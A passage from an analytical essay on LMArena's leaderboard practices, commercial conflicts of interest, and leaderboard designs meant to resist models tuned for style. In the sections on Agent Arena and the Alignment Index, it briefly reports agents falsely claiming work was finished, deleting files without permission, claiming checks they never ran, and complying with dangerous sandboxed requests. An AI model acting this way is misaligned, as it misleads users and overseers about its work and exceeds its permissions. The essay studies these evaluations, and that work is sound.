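*The Leaderboard Illusion* called for five changes, which Singh and colleagues described as urgent and easy to make. Arena has adopted one and part of another.

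| Recommendation | Outcome | Arena's rule or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Refused | It publishes results only for publicly available models |
| Cap the number of private variants, for example at three at a time | Refused | Any developer may test several, within the site's capacity |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Not adopted | It retires models that are unavailable, outdated or worse than cheaper ones |
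| Show models according to how uncertain their scores are | Partly adopted | It samples public models "typically" equally, with adjustments |
| Disclose which models it has removed | Adopted | It has kept a public list since June 2025 |

The dispute over the first recommendation concerns only private models. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer can't stop the test, and Arena publishes the score whatever it is. LMArena defended its practice for private models by arguing that a good benchmark should help people find the best model. Publishing scores for models nobody can use could also confuse buyers and reveal a company's plans. But Arena could avoid most of these problems by waiting until a developer releases its chosen model, then adding the other scores in a footnote like the one Willison proposed.

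On the second point, LMArena replied that larger companies submit more models because they develop more. That is probably true, but it doesn't address the objection that each extra variant also brings the developer more data. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that when Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Arena had run more than 300 pre-release tests by late April 2025, about two years after the site opened, according to its blog. Meta's 27 variants in early 2025 could therefore account for up to 9% of the total.

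A cap of three would have real drawbacks. Singh and colleagues wanted it to apply to a whole company, so a developer preparing a large model, a small one and a coding model could test only one version of each. A higher cap would avoid this and still limit how much a developer could gain by choosing among variants.

### Did leading models get too many battles?

The audit found that on their busiest days between January and March 2025, one Google model and one OpenAI model each appeared in 34% of battles. The highest daily share was 22% for any xAI model and 3.3% for any model from the small developer Reka. These are peaks for single models, not the companies' usual shares.

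The audit counted 38 public models as still active. If Arena had shown them equally often, each would have appeared in about 5% of battles, since each battle has two models. LMArena did not dispute the 34%. It said it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience.

Under the May 2025 policy, a new model had a weight of 5 until it reached 3,000 votes, models in the top ten had a weight of 3, and most others had a weight of 1. With one new model, the top ten and 27 others, the weights add up to 5 + 30 + 27 = 62. The new model would fill about 8% of the places. With two places per battle, it would appear in about 16% of battles.

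That is less than half of 34%. Some of the difference could be chance, because Singh and colleagues collected only about 150 battles a day and reported the highest daily figure, which chance tends to inflate. But with 150 battles, chance would typically move a day's figure by only three or four percentage points. Either Arena was using different weights in early 2025, or it was showing some models more often than its rules implied.

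Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to use a method that its own founders had proposed in 2024. It favours pairs of models for which one more vote would reduce the uncertainty most. If v measures how much the results for a pair vary and n is the number of votes so far, the chance of choosing that pair is proportional to:

√(v / n) − √(v / (n + 1))

If two pairs of models had equally variable results, a pair with 100 votes would be about 1,000 times as likely to come up as one with 10,000. This uses votes efficiently, but visitors would see many obscure models and fewer of the best ones, which is a reasonable concern for a site that relies on unpaid voters.

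Arena has partly addressed the uneven rate at which models appear in battles. In July 2025 it began giving less weight to battles between models that appear often, so that frequent appearances don't distort the scores. Its current policy says that a public model's chance of appearing is "typically uniform", with adjustments for the integrity of the leaderboard and for visitors' experience. The April 2026 version listed extra battles for new or leading models as one such adjustment. The current version omits that example, so outsiders can't tell whether the practice has ended.

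Reweighting can make the scores fair even when some models appear more often, but it doesn't give the other developers the prompts they missed. Models with fewer battles also still have wider margins of error.

### The 205 retired models

Singh and colleagues also reported that Arena had "silently deprecated" 205 of 243 public models by cutting their appearances to almost nothing, while officially listing only 47 as retired. The Decoder and others repeated both figures. At least nine models must be in both groups, because 205 and 47 add up to 252. Even if all 47 listed models are among the 205, Arena retired 158 models, or 65% of the total, without listing them.

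Many of these removals were probably justified. Some developers had shut down their old models, and visitors gain little from comparing chatbots that are two years out of date. But Singh and colleagues found that some of the retired models didn't meet Arena's stated conditions for retirement. LMArena didn't contest the count in its reply and promised to mark retired models clearly.

The audit argued that removals hurt open models most. By its count, 89% of fully open-source models and 87.8% of open-weight ones were inactive, modestly more than the 80% of proprietary ones. Open models made up 64% of those silently retired, close to their share of all the models, which the same figures imply was about 60%.

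Removing models can distort the ranking even when the removals are fair to each group. In one of the audit's simulations, model B beats model D 90% of the time on one kind of task but only 20% of the time on another. Most early battles involve the first task, and most later ones the second. If D leaves halfway through, B keeps its early wins and avoids most of its later losses, so it ends up ranked too high. With four models and 2,000 battles, removing D also changed the order of the other three.

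This could happen on Arena, where the mix of prompts has changed a lot. But Singh and colleagues chose the win rates for their simulation and didn't measure how much real removals had changed Arena's ranks. They also warned that removals could split the models into groups that are never matched against each other, which would make scores from different groups impossible to compare. They showed this in a simulation too, but didn't establish that it had happened on Arena.

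Singh and colleagues proposed retiring the bottom 30% of each licence group. This would preserve variety, but if the weakest proprietary models were better than most open ones, Arena would have to drop better models and keep worse ones. LMArena did not reply directly to the proposal. Its May 2025 policy allowed it to retire a model with 3,000 votes if there were two newer ones in the same series "and/or" if more than three developers offered better models at the same price or less. They had complained that the "and/or" made the rule impossible to audit. The current policy no longer includes the rule. Arena now reserves the right to retire models and gives some possible reasons.

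Disclosure has improved much more. Since 15 June 2025, Arena has kept a public list of models retired from battles. Developers and researchers can now see a bad removal and object to it, though the list doesn't prevent one.

### From a Berkeley project to a $3.1 billion company

Arena began at the University of California, Berkeley, with volunteers, academic funding and sponsors, according to *LMArena*, Zhang's company profile for Contrary Research. In April 2025, the same month as Maverick's release and the audit, its leaders announced that they were starting a company. LMArena wrote that it hadn't fully worked out a business model, but that AI companies wanted neutral evaluation to help them develop their models faster.

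| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The founders announce the company |
| May 2025 | It raises $100 million in seed funding |
| September 2025 | It starts selling AI Evaluations |
| January 2026 | It raises $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion |
| June 2026 | It reports annualized revenue of $100 million |
| October 2026 | It raises $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion |

LMArena (2026) said in its January press release that its $1.7 billion valuation was nearly triple that of the previous May. Annualized revenue was $30 million at the time, according to HedgeCo's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026), and it more than tripled in the next six months.

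Annualized revenue is recent revenue projected over a full year, so $100 million doesn't mean Arena had already earned that much. Its customers pay by usage rather than by fixed subscription, and Constantin reported that Arena's chief executive acknowledged the income was not recurring. If a few large developers ran fewer tests, revenue could fall quickly.

### How payments could affect the ranking

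Arena's main customers are AI developers, so it depends on money from companies whose products it ranks. Zhang lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta among its customers, and Sacra, which researches private companies, thinks a small number of AI developers and large businesses probably supplied most of the early revenue. Customers receive detailed evaluations based on visitors' votes, samples of the feedback and guaranteed delivery dates, according to LMArena's *AI Evaluations*.

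The crudest abuse would be to change a customer's score. This would be hard to hide if outsiders could recalculate the ranking from all the votes. In 2025 Arena promised to publish all the votes, but in its current policy it says only that it releases "a fraction of the data". Arena still says that anyone can audit the leaderboard, but outsiders who have only a fraction of the votes can check the method and can't confirm that the remaining votes would produce the same ranks.

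Arena could also favour customers through decisions that look routine, such as which votes to discard as suspicious or repetitive, how often models appear and when to retire them. In July 2025, removing repeated prompts alone filtered out about 10% of votes. Each decision can have a sensible justification and still help some developers more than others. An employee who knows one option would upset a large customer might choose the other without intending to change a rank.

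A customer can also gain without favouritism from Arena. If honest feedback shows that voters prefer longer explanations and more praise, the customer can train its next model to suit those tastes. A developer that can't afford the service can still get conversations from Arena's private tests, but probably less analysis of what voters liked.

This is the most likely way for money to affect ranks, and it gives Arena a stake in the dispute over variants. Sacra says revenue grows with the number of evaluations, battles and votes that customers buy, so a strict cap on variants would probably reduce it. Arena refused a cap in the spring of 2025, months before its first sale, so the money can't fully explain the refusal. But it was already considering charging developers for evaluations, according to Maginative's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*.

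Arena guarantees that every battle includes at least one public model and that at least 20% of battles involve only public ones, so up to 80% could include an unreleased model. The policy doesn't include the actual share or a list of which private tests developers pay for.

### Arena's defence

Arena says the public leaderboard will always be free, and that it evaluates every publicly released model by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest". Developers don't have to buy the paid service to appear on the leaderboard. Arena also promises flexible prices for nonprofit institutions and developers of open-weight models.

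Arena's stronger argument is that favouritism would be bad for business. When the founders announced the company, they wrote that staying neutral and earning trust would "always be essential to the success of our business". If developers believed that a rival could buy a higher rank, they would stop advertising their own ranks and might stop paying for evaluations. In an October 2026 announcement quoted by IT之家 (2026), Arena again described itself as a neutral third party.

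This incentive deters only favouritism that people can detect. A fabricated score could destroy Arena's reputation, but a sampling decision that slightly favoured one company would probably go unnoticed. Andreessen Horowitz, one of Arena's investors, lists "maintaining neutrality under commercial pressure" among the company's challenges. The investors also have interests of their own. Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures, which led the October round, have also invested in companies that Arena ranks, Lightspeed in Anthropic and Khosla in OpenAI.

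### The comparison with credit-rating agencies

Credit-rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest. They judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and since the 1970s the borrowers have usually paid for the ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage-backed securities that later failed. Banks could also approach several agencies and use the most favourable rating, much as a developer can test several variants of a model and publish the best score.

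Arena differs from a rating agency in two ways that make favouritism harder. Its scores come from visitors' votes, not from its own analysts' opinions. Its ranking is also relative. An agency can give every customer a top rating, but Arena can't raise every customer's score relative to the others, though it lets models with close scores share a rank. Favouring one large customer therefore puts the other customers at a disadvantage, and they have the money and expertise to investigate.

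That protection is much weaker for developers who don't pay. If Arena's rules gave all its large customers a small advantage over university laboratories and small open-source teams, no customer would have a reason to complain. The audit's complaints about sampling and data access were about this kind of advantage, although they concerned a period before Arena sold evaluations. The United States also regulates rating agencies, while Arena mostly writes its own rules.

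### Do paying customers rank higher?

No published study has tested this. Simply comparing customers with other developers wouldn't settle it, because the companies that can spend most on evaluations can also spend most on building models. They would tend to rank higher even if Arena were neutral.

A better test would follow the same developers over time. Suppose a developer's models gain 25 points relative to their rivals after it starts paying Arena, but only 5 points in blind votes on another site that it doesn't pay. The extra 20 points would suggest that the paid service had helped on Arena specifically. Researchers would then need to find out whether the developer had used the feedback to tune its models or Arena had treated them differently. It would help to recalculate the scores using the sampling rates and all the votes, including those Arena had filtered out. For this test, Arena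 would have to publish its customers' names and when each started paying.

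## Leaderboard designs that resist tuning for style

Disclosure and submission rules can stop a developer from entering one model and releasing another, but not from tuning a model for voters and releasing that same model. Preventing such tuning requires changing what a leaderboard measures or who judges.

Training on votes can raise a model's rank. In October 2026 Arena reported that it had trained FLUX.2-dev, an image generator, on five million of its visitors' votes combined with explicit quality criteria. The model rose to second place on Arena's live text-to-image leaderboard. Its images may have improved, so this doesn't show that the leaderboard ranked it too high. A direct test would be to train one copy of a model for better content and another only for a more pleasing style, then enter both and compare their ranks.

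### Votes cast during ordinary chats

SEAL Showdown, Scale AI's leaderboard, collects votes from people who are already using its chat application. They can decline a comparison before seeing either answer, and the models' names stay hidden until they vote. The conversation then continues from the answer they chose, so a careless choice can make the rest of it slightly worse. Many Arena visitors, by contrast, only want to test the models. Jung and colleagues found 205 near-identical prompts asking how many r's are in "strawberry" in about three months of Arena votes.

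Showdown also makes it harder to train on the leaderboard's own data. Scale AI doesn't share the votes behind the ranking with outside parties, and it waits 60 days before sharing similar data. The delay hides what people are currently asking about but does little to hide their taste in style, which can stay the same for much longer. On Arena, for example, the effect of response length on votes hardly changed in eight months.

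Showdown's users liked long answers too. Scale AI adjusted the ranking of 13 models for length, formatting and loading time, first separately and then together.

| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Loading time only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, extended reasoning | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
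| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 10 | 5 | 11 | 9 |

The two Gemini models wrote the longest answers and lost three places each. So collecting votes during ordinary use doesn't by itself remove the advantage of length, and Showdown still relies on a statistical correction. Correcting for loading time can also be unfair, because a model that takes longer to reason may give a better answer. Scale AI found that extended reasoning helped Claude models on difficult prompts, but most of its users' prompts were easier.

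Scale AI does not report the total number of votes or any test of whether its leaderboard resists deliberate tuning. Its users still judge one answer at a time. After each vote, the application suggests switching to the winning model. Scale AI could therefore record how long people stay with that model, which would show whether they tire of an appealing style.

Arena has adopted a similar method. According to its changelog, since March 2026 it has turned 10% of its visitors' chats with a single model into battles, which have longer and harder prompts. But these voters favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier answers, perhaps because the style was familiar. Arena now corrects for this bias, which would otherwise have gained votes for developers whose models were already popular.

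Scale AI and Arena both sell evaluation services, so each has a commercial interest in having its own design accepted as the trustworthy one.

### Voters who know the subject

Expert voters should be harder to impress with confident mistakes. For *LitReview Arena* (2026), Zhao, Chen and colleagues recruited 105 people who had written AI research papers and matched them to topics they knew. The experts compared anonymous literature reviews and gave written reasons for their choices. They were told not to put too much weight on fluent prose or long citation lists. In about 3,000 judgments, AI systems won only 23% of the decisive matches against reviews written by people.

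This approach is hard to scale. Arena's text leaderboard has about 3,000 times as many votes, and recruiting specialists for every subject its visitors raise would be impractical. SciArena covers a wider range by collecting votes on the answers models give to scientific questions using published papers. Zhao and colleagues argue that SciArena is too general to assess literature reviews properly.

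People who know the task can still be swayed by presentation. In *DSArena*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked users of a data-analysis platform to submit their own data and compare two complete reports on it, collecting 2,038 votes from 779 people on 12 models. These voters knew what they wanted from the analysis but weren't necessarily trained in statistics.

On DSArena, a report with one standard deviation more figures than its rival had 68% higher odds of winning, after Sun and colleagues adjusted for the models and eight other features. That is equivalent to a lead of about 90 Arena points, roughly twice the effect of a one-standard-deviation difference in length on Arena. Word count had no clear effect on DSArena. Extra figures can reflect extra analysis, so part of the advantage may be deserved, but the result also gives developers who want votes a reason to add charts.

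In 37 comparisons, three automatic judges agreed that one report was more correct and the other had better figures. Users chose the more correct report only 40.5% of the time, while the judges chose it 68% to 78% of the time. The judges' higher rates are partly circular, since the same judges had decided which report was more correct. With so few cases, the users' true rate could be from about 25% to 56%, and even 56% would be disappointing for people judging work on their own data.

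Both projects compared existing systems. Neither result shows how a model trained specifically to please these voters would do.

### Rankings based on finished tasks

In Agent Arena, which Arena launched in June 2026, people give a whole job to an AI agent, a model that can run commands, edit files and search the web. They don't compare two answers. Arena assigns a model at random, records what happens, and calculates:

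effect of a model = average outcome in its sessions − average outcome across an equal mix of models

Random assignment keeps the hardest jobs from going mostly to one model. The first version averaged five signals.

| Signal | What counts in the model's favour | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user clicks "approve" at the end of the task | User |
| Praise or complaint | The user's messages contain more praise than complaints | User |
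| Steerability | The user accepts the agent's fix after a correction | User |
| Command recovery | The agent quickly gets past a failed command | Computer |
| Tool errors | The agent doesn't call a tool that doesn't exist | Computer |

Tone doesn't affect whether a command works, so style, the usual way to gain an undeserved high rank, doesn't improve the last two signals. The other three still depend on how the user feels. Arena also found that agents sometimes present unfinished work as complete, which it calls "bluffing", and a user who believes the agent may click "approve".

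Arena has also had to fix its signals. Until 30 September, a model could earn credit for steerability only by fixing a mistake, so one that got everything right the first time earned none. On 12 October, Arena replaced the command-recovery signal with the number of failures per command, as determined by an automatic judge. A developer might now lower an agent's failure rate by having it run many trivial commands, unless the judge ignores them. If a job has two failures in ten commands, adding ten trivial commands that succeed cuts the rate from 20% to 10%. Arena also found that automatic judges are biased toward their own answers, preferring them 70% more often than people do.

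By 22 November the coding ranking alone covered 69 models and more than a million sessions. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 first, 107 points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. On task completion, Fable was only four points ahead of Opus and eight behind Claude Sonnet 5.5. Most of its overall lead must therefore come from the other signals: praise, steerability and reliable use of commands. Fable may well need fewer corrections, but the completion score is more useful to someone who cares only whether the job gets done.

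The Alignment Index, which Arena introduced on 8 October 2026, addresses bluffing more directly. It checks 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions for unauthorized actions, false attribution and false claims that work is finished. Arena reported that newer generations did better, but that even leading models deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't. Claude Opus 5.5, second for coding in November, was sixth on this index in October, according to IT之家. A model that lies about its work to win approval should lose points on this index, though one that says little about its work might avoid the penalty without being more reliable.

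Another Arena ranking shows why a model's actions need checking as well as its words. On 3 December, Arena published the results of giving 15 open-weight models 735 dangerous requests, five times each, in a sandbox cut off from the internet. The models complied in about 15% of runs, according to *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026), by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技. In 29.5% of cases, a model took some action before refusing. That action may often have been harmless, but a judge who read only the final reply would have missed it.

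Arena's description of Agent Arena doesn't include a test against deliberate tuning, and nobody appears to have published one for the Alignment Index. Arena also promotes its own product, Max, which passes each job to another company's model. In October it advertised Max as achieving "frontier performance in Agent Arena" (Arena, 2026).

### One wordy model in four rankings

An example with invented models shows how much the choice of measure matters. Models A and B write 200-token answers, and model C writes 600-token answers with weaker content. If all three wrote in the same style, voters would give A 1,500 points, B 1,485 and C 1,470. C's extra length adds 62 points, the middle estimate from the earlier calculation for these lengths. C also sounds more certain than the others, which adds another 20 points. Style control doesn't measure how certain an answer sounds.

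C's raw score is therefore 1,470 + 62 + 20 = 1,552. Style control removes the 62 points for length, leaving 1,490. Each model attempts 4,000 randomly assigned programming tasks, and software tests determine whether the result works. Users praise the work of A and B in 60% of tasks and the work of C in 75%.

| Model | Raw votes | Style-adjusted votes | Tasks completed | Average of completion and praise |
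|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,500 (2nd) | 1,500 (1st) | 72% (1st) | 66% (2nd) |
| B | 1,485 (3rd) | 1,485 (3rd) | 69% (2nd) | 64.5% (3rd) |
| C | 1,552 (1st) | 1,490 (2nd) | 66% (3rd) | 70.5% (1st) |

Model C ranks first on raw votes, second after style control, and last on completed tasks. The difference between two completion rates typically varies by only about one percentage point by chance, so C's last place is probably not bad luck. But averaging completion with praise puts C back in first place. A ranking based on outcomes resists tuning only to the extent that those outcomes don't depend on users' opinions of the model.

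Votes and outcomes don't always conflict. In November 2026 Arena reported training a model using only rewards from an AI agent that tried out the applications the model built. The model gained 50 Arena points, so voters evidently liked applications that worked.

### Scoring accuracy separately

In July 2026 Arena added an optional ranking based on factual accuracy as well as votes. Its system picks battles at random, extracts the claims it can check on the web, and has AI search agents estimate the probability that each is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison. Arena then combines these results with the votes, giving accuracy a weight of 25%.

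Arena checked more than two million claims from about 170,000 battles and found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and votes. As Arena gave accuracy more weight in the ranking, OpenAI's models mostly rose, while Anthropic's and Google's fell or stayed level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell heavily. Three months earlier, Arena had announced Ernie 5.1 as the top model from a Chinese lab. Such a fall shows that a model did better in votes than its accuracy warranted, but it doesn't show that the developer tuned the model for voters.

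Arena says the 25% weight makes it essentially impossible for an inaccurate model to come first. That may be too optimistic. If the combined score behaves roughly like a weighted average, model C's 52-point lead over A in raw votes would survive unless C was more than 156 points behind on accuracy:

0.75 × 52 = 0.25 × 156

Using an average also leaves a loophole. Suppose four of an answer's five claims are true (80%), while 85% of its rival's are. If the first answer adds five facts that everybody knows, its average rises to 90% and it wins the factual comparison without correcting its mistake. The added length also tends to win votes. Arena doesn't report testing whether a developer could exploit this. The check also misses false claims that nobody can look up, such as an agent's claim that it ran all the tests.

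A leaderboard can't score accuracy alone, because a model could avoid false claims by making no claims at all. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) gives this as a reason not to set the weight on accuracy at 100%.

Zhao and colleagues asked their experts for five separate verdicts on each pair of literature reviews. The best AI system, GPT-5.2, was 29 points behind the human-written reviews on supporting claims with citations, but 249 behind on suggesting new research. A single score would have hidden that difference. But separate ratings may work less well with untrained voters, since they did not significantly help the human raters in *Style Over Substance*.

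Neither ranking scores tone. A leaderboard could publish separate scores for tone, helpfulness and accuracy, so that people who want a cheerful model could find one without cheerfulness counting toward accuracy.

### Letting readers set the weights

Jung and colleagues built an interface that lets readers choose which kinds of prompt matter to them and recalculates the ranking of 53 models. They sorted the 135,634 Arena votes into 8 broad topics and 53 narrower ones. About 30% of the prompts concerned software and AI development, so those topics strongly influence the standard ranking. A reader who wants help with travel plans can set the weight of those topics to zero.

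Letting readers weight prompts makes it less useful for a developer to tune a model to whatever Arena's visitors ask about most, because readers no longer share one mix of topics. But a style that wins votes on every topic would still help a model, because readers can't weight style. Jung and colleagues tried the interface with ten people to learn how they would use it, but didn't test whether it resists tuning.

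Rankings on narrow topics are also noisy. The average narrow topic has about 2,560 votes, or 97 battles per model. By the formula for luck in Arena scores, a model's score would typically be off by about 347 / √97, or 35 points. That is more than the 26 points that separated Arena's top ten in November 2026.

Leaderboards could also let readers decide how much style should count. In the example, C stays ahead of A until a reader removes 84% of the effect of length (52 of the 62 points). Someone who likes thorough answers might reasonably remove only half and choose C. Arena's method would also allow any weight for accuracy, but when Arena launched the factuality ranking, users could not change the 25% weight.

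### Rewriting answers at random

A randomised experiment would separate the effect of style from that of content, which style control can't do. In each battle, the site would randomly show either a model's original answer or a plain version, rewritten by another model to make the same claims without praise, padding or decorative formatting. Voters wouldn't know which version they were seeing. If the model won 57% of its battles with the original answers and 50% with the plain ones, its style would account for seven percentage points of its win rate.

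With the same 5% and 80% targets as in the earlier comparison of answer lengths, detecting a difference of d takes about this many votes on each version:

n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.25) / d²

Detecting a difference of seven percentage points would take 800 votes per version, and detecting one of three percentage points, worth about 21 Arena points, would take about 4,400. Arena could collect that many votes for leading models. A ranking could then use only the votes on plain versions, which would remove most of the reward for praise and padding.

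The main difficulty is rewriting answers without changing their content. A model that shortens an answer may drop a useful step or add a mistake, and the experiment would then count that change in content as a change in style. Experts would have to compare a sample of the versions to catch such errors. Visitors would also wait longer and sometimes get an answer they liked less. Rewriting would not remove a false claim, or advice that wrongly takes the user's side in a quarrel, because those are part of the content.

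Neither Showdown nor Agent Arena does this. Arena plans to randomise other parts of its agents, including the system prompt, so it could assign some sessions a prompt that asks for plain answers. That would be easier than rewriting, but the prompt might also change what the agent does.

Researchers could run a small version of this test without Arena's help, using the published battles of the experimental Maverick. They could show some new voters the original pairs of answers and others the same pairs with Maverick's answers rewritten. With 2,000 votes on each version, they could detect a difference of about 4.5 percentage points. The result would show how much of Maverick's appeal came from its writing style.
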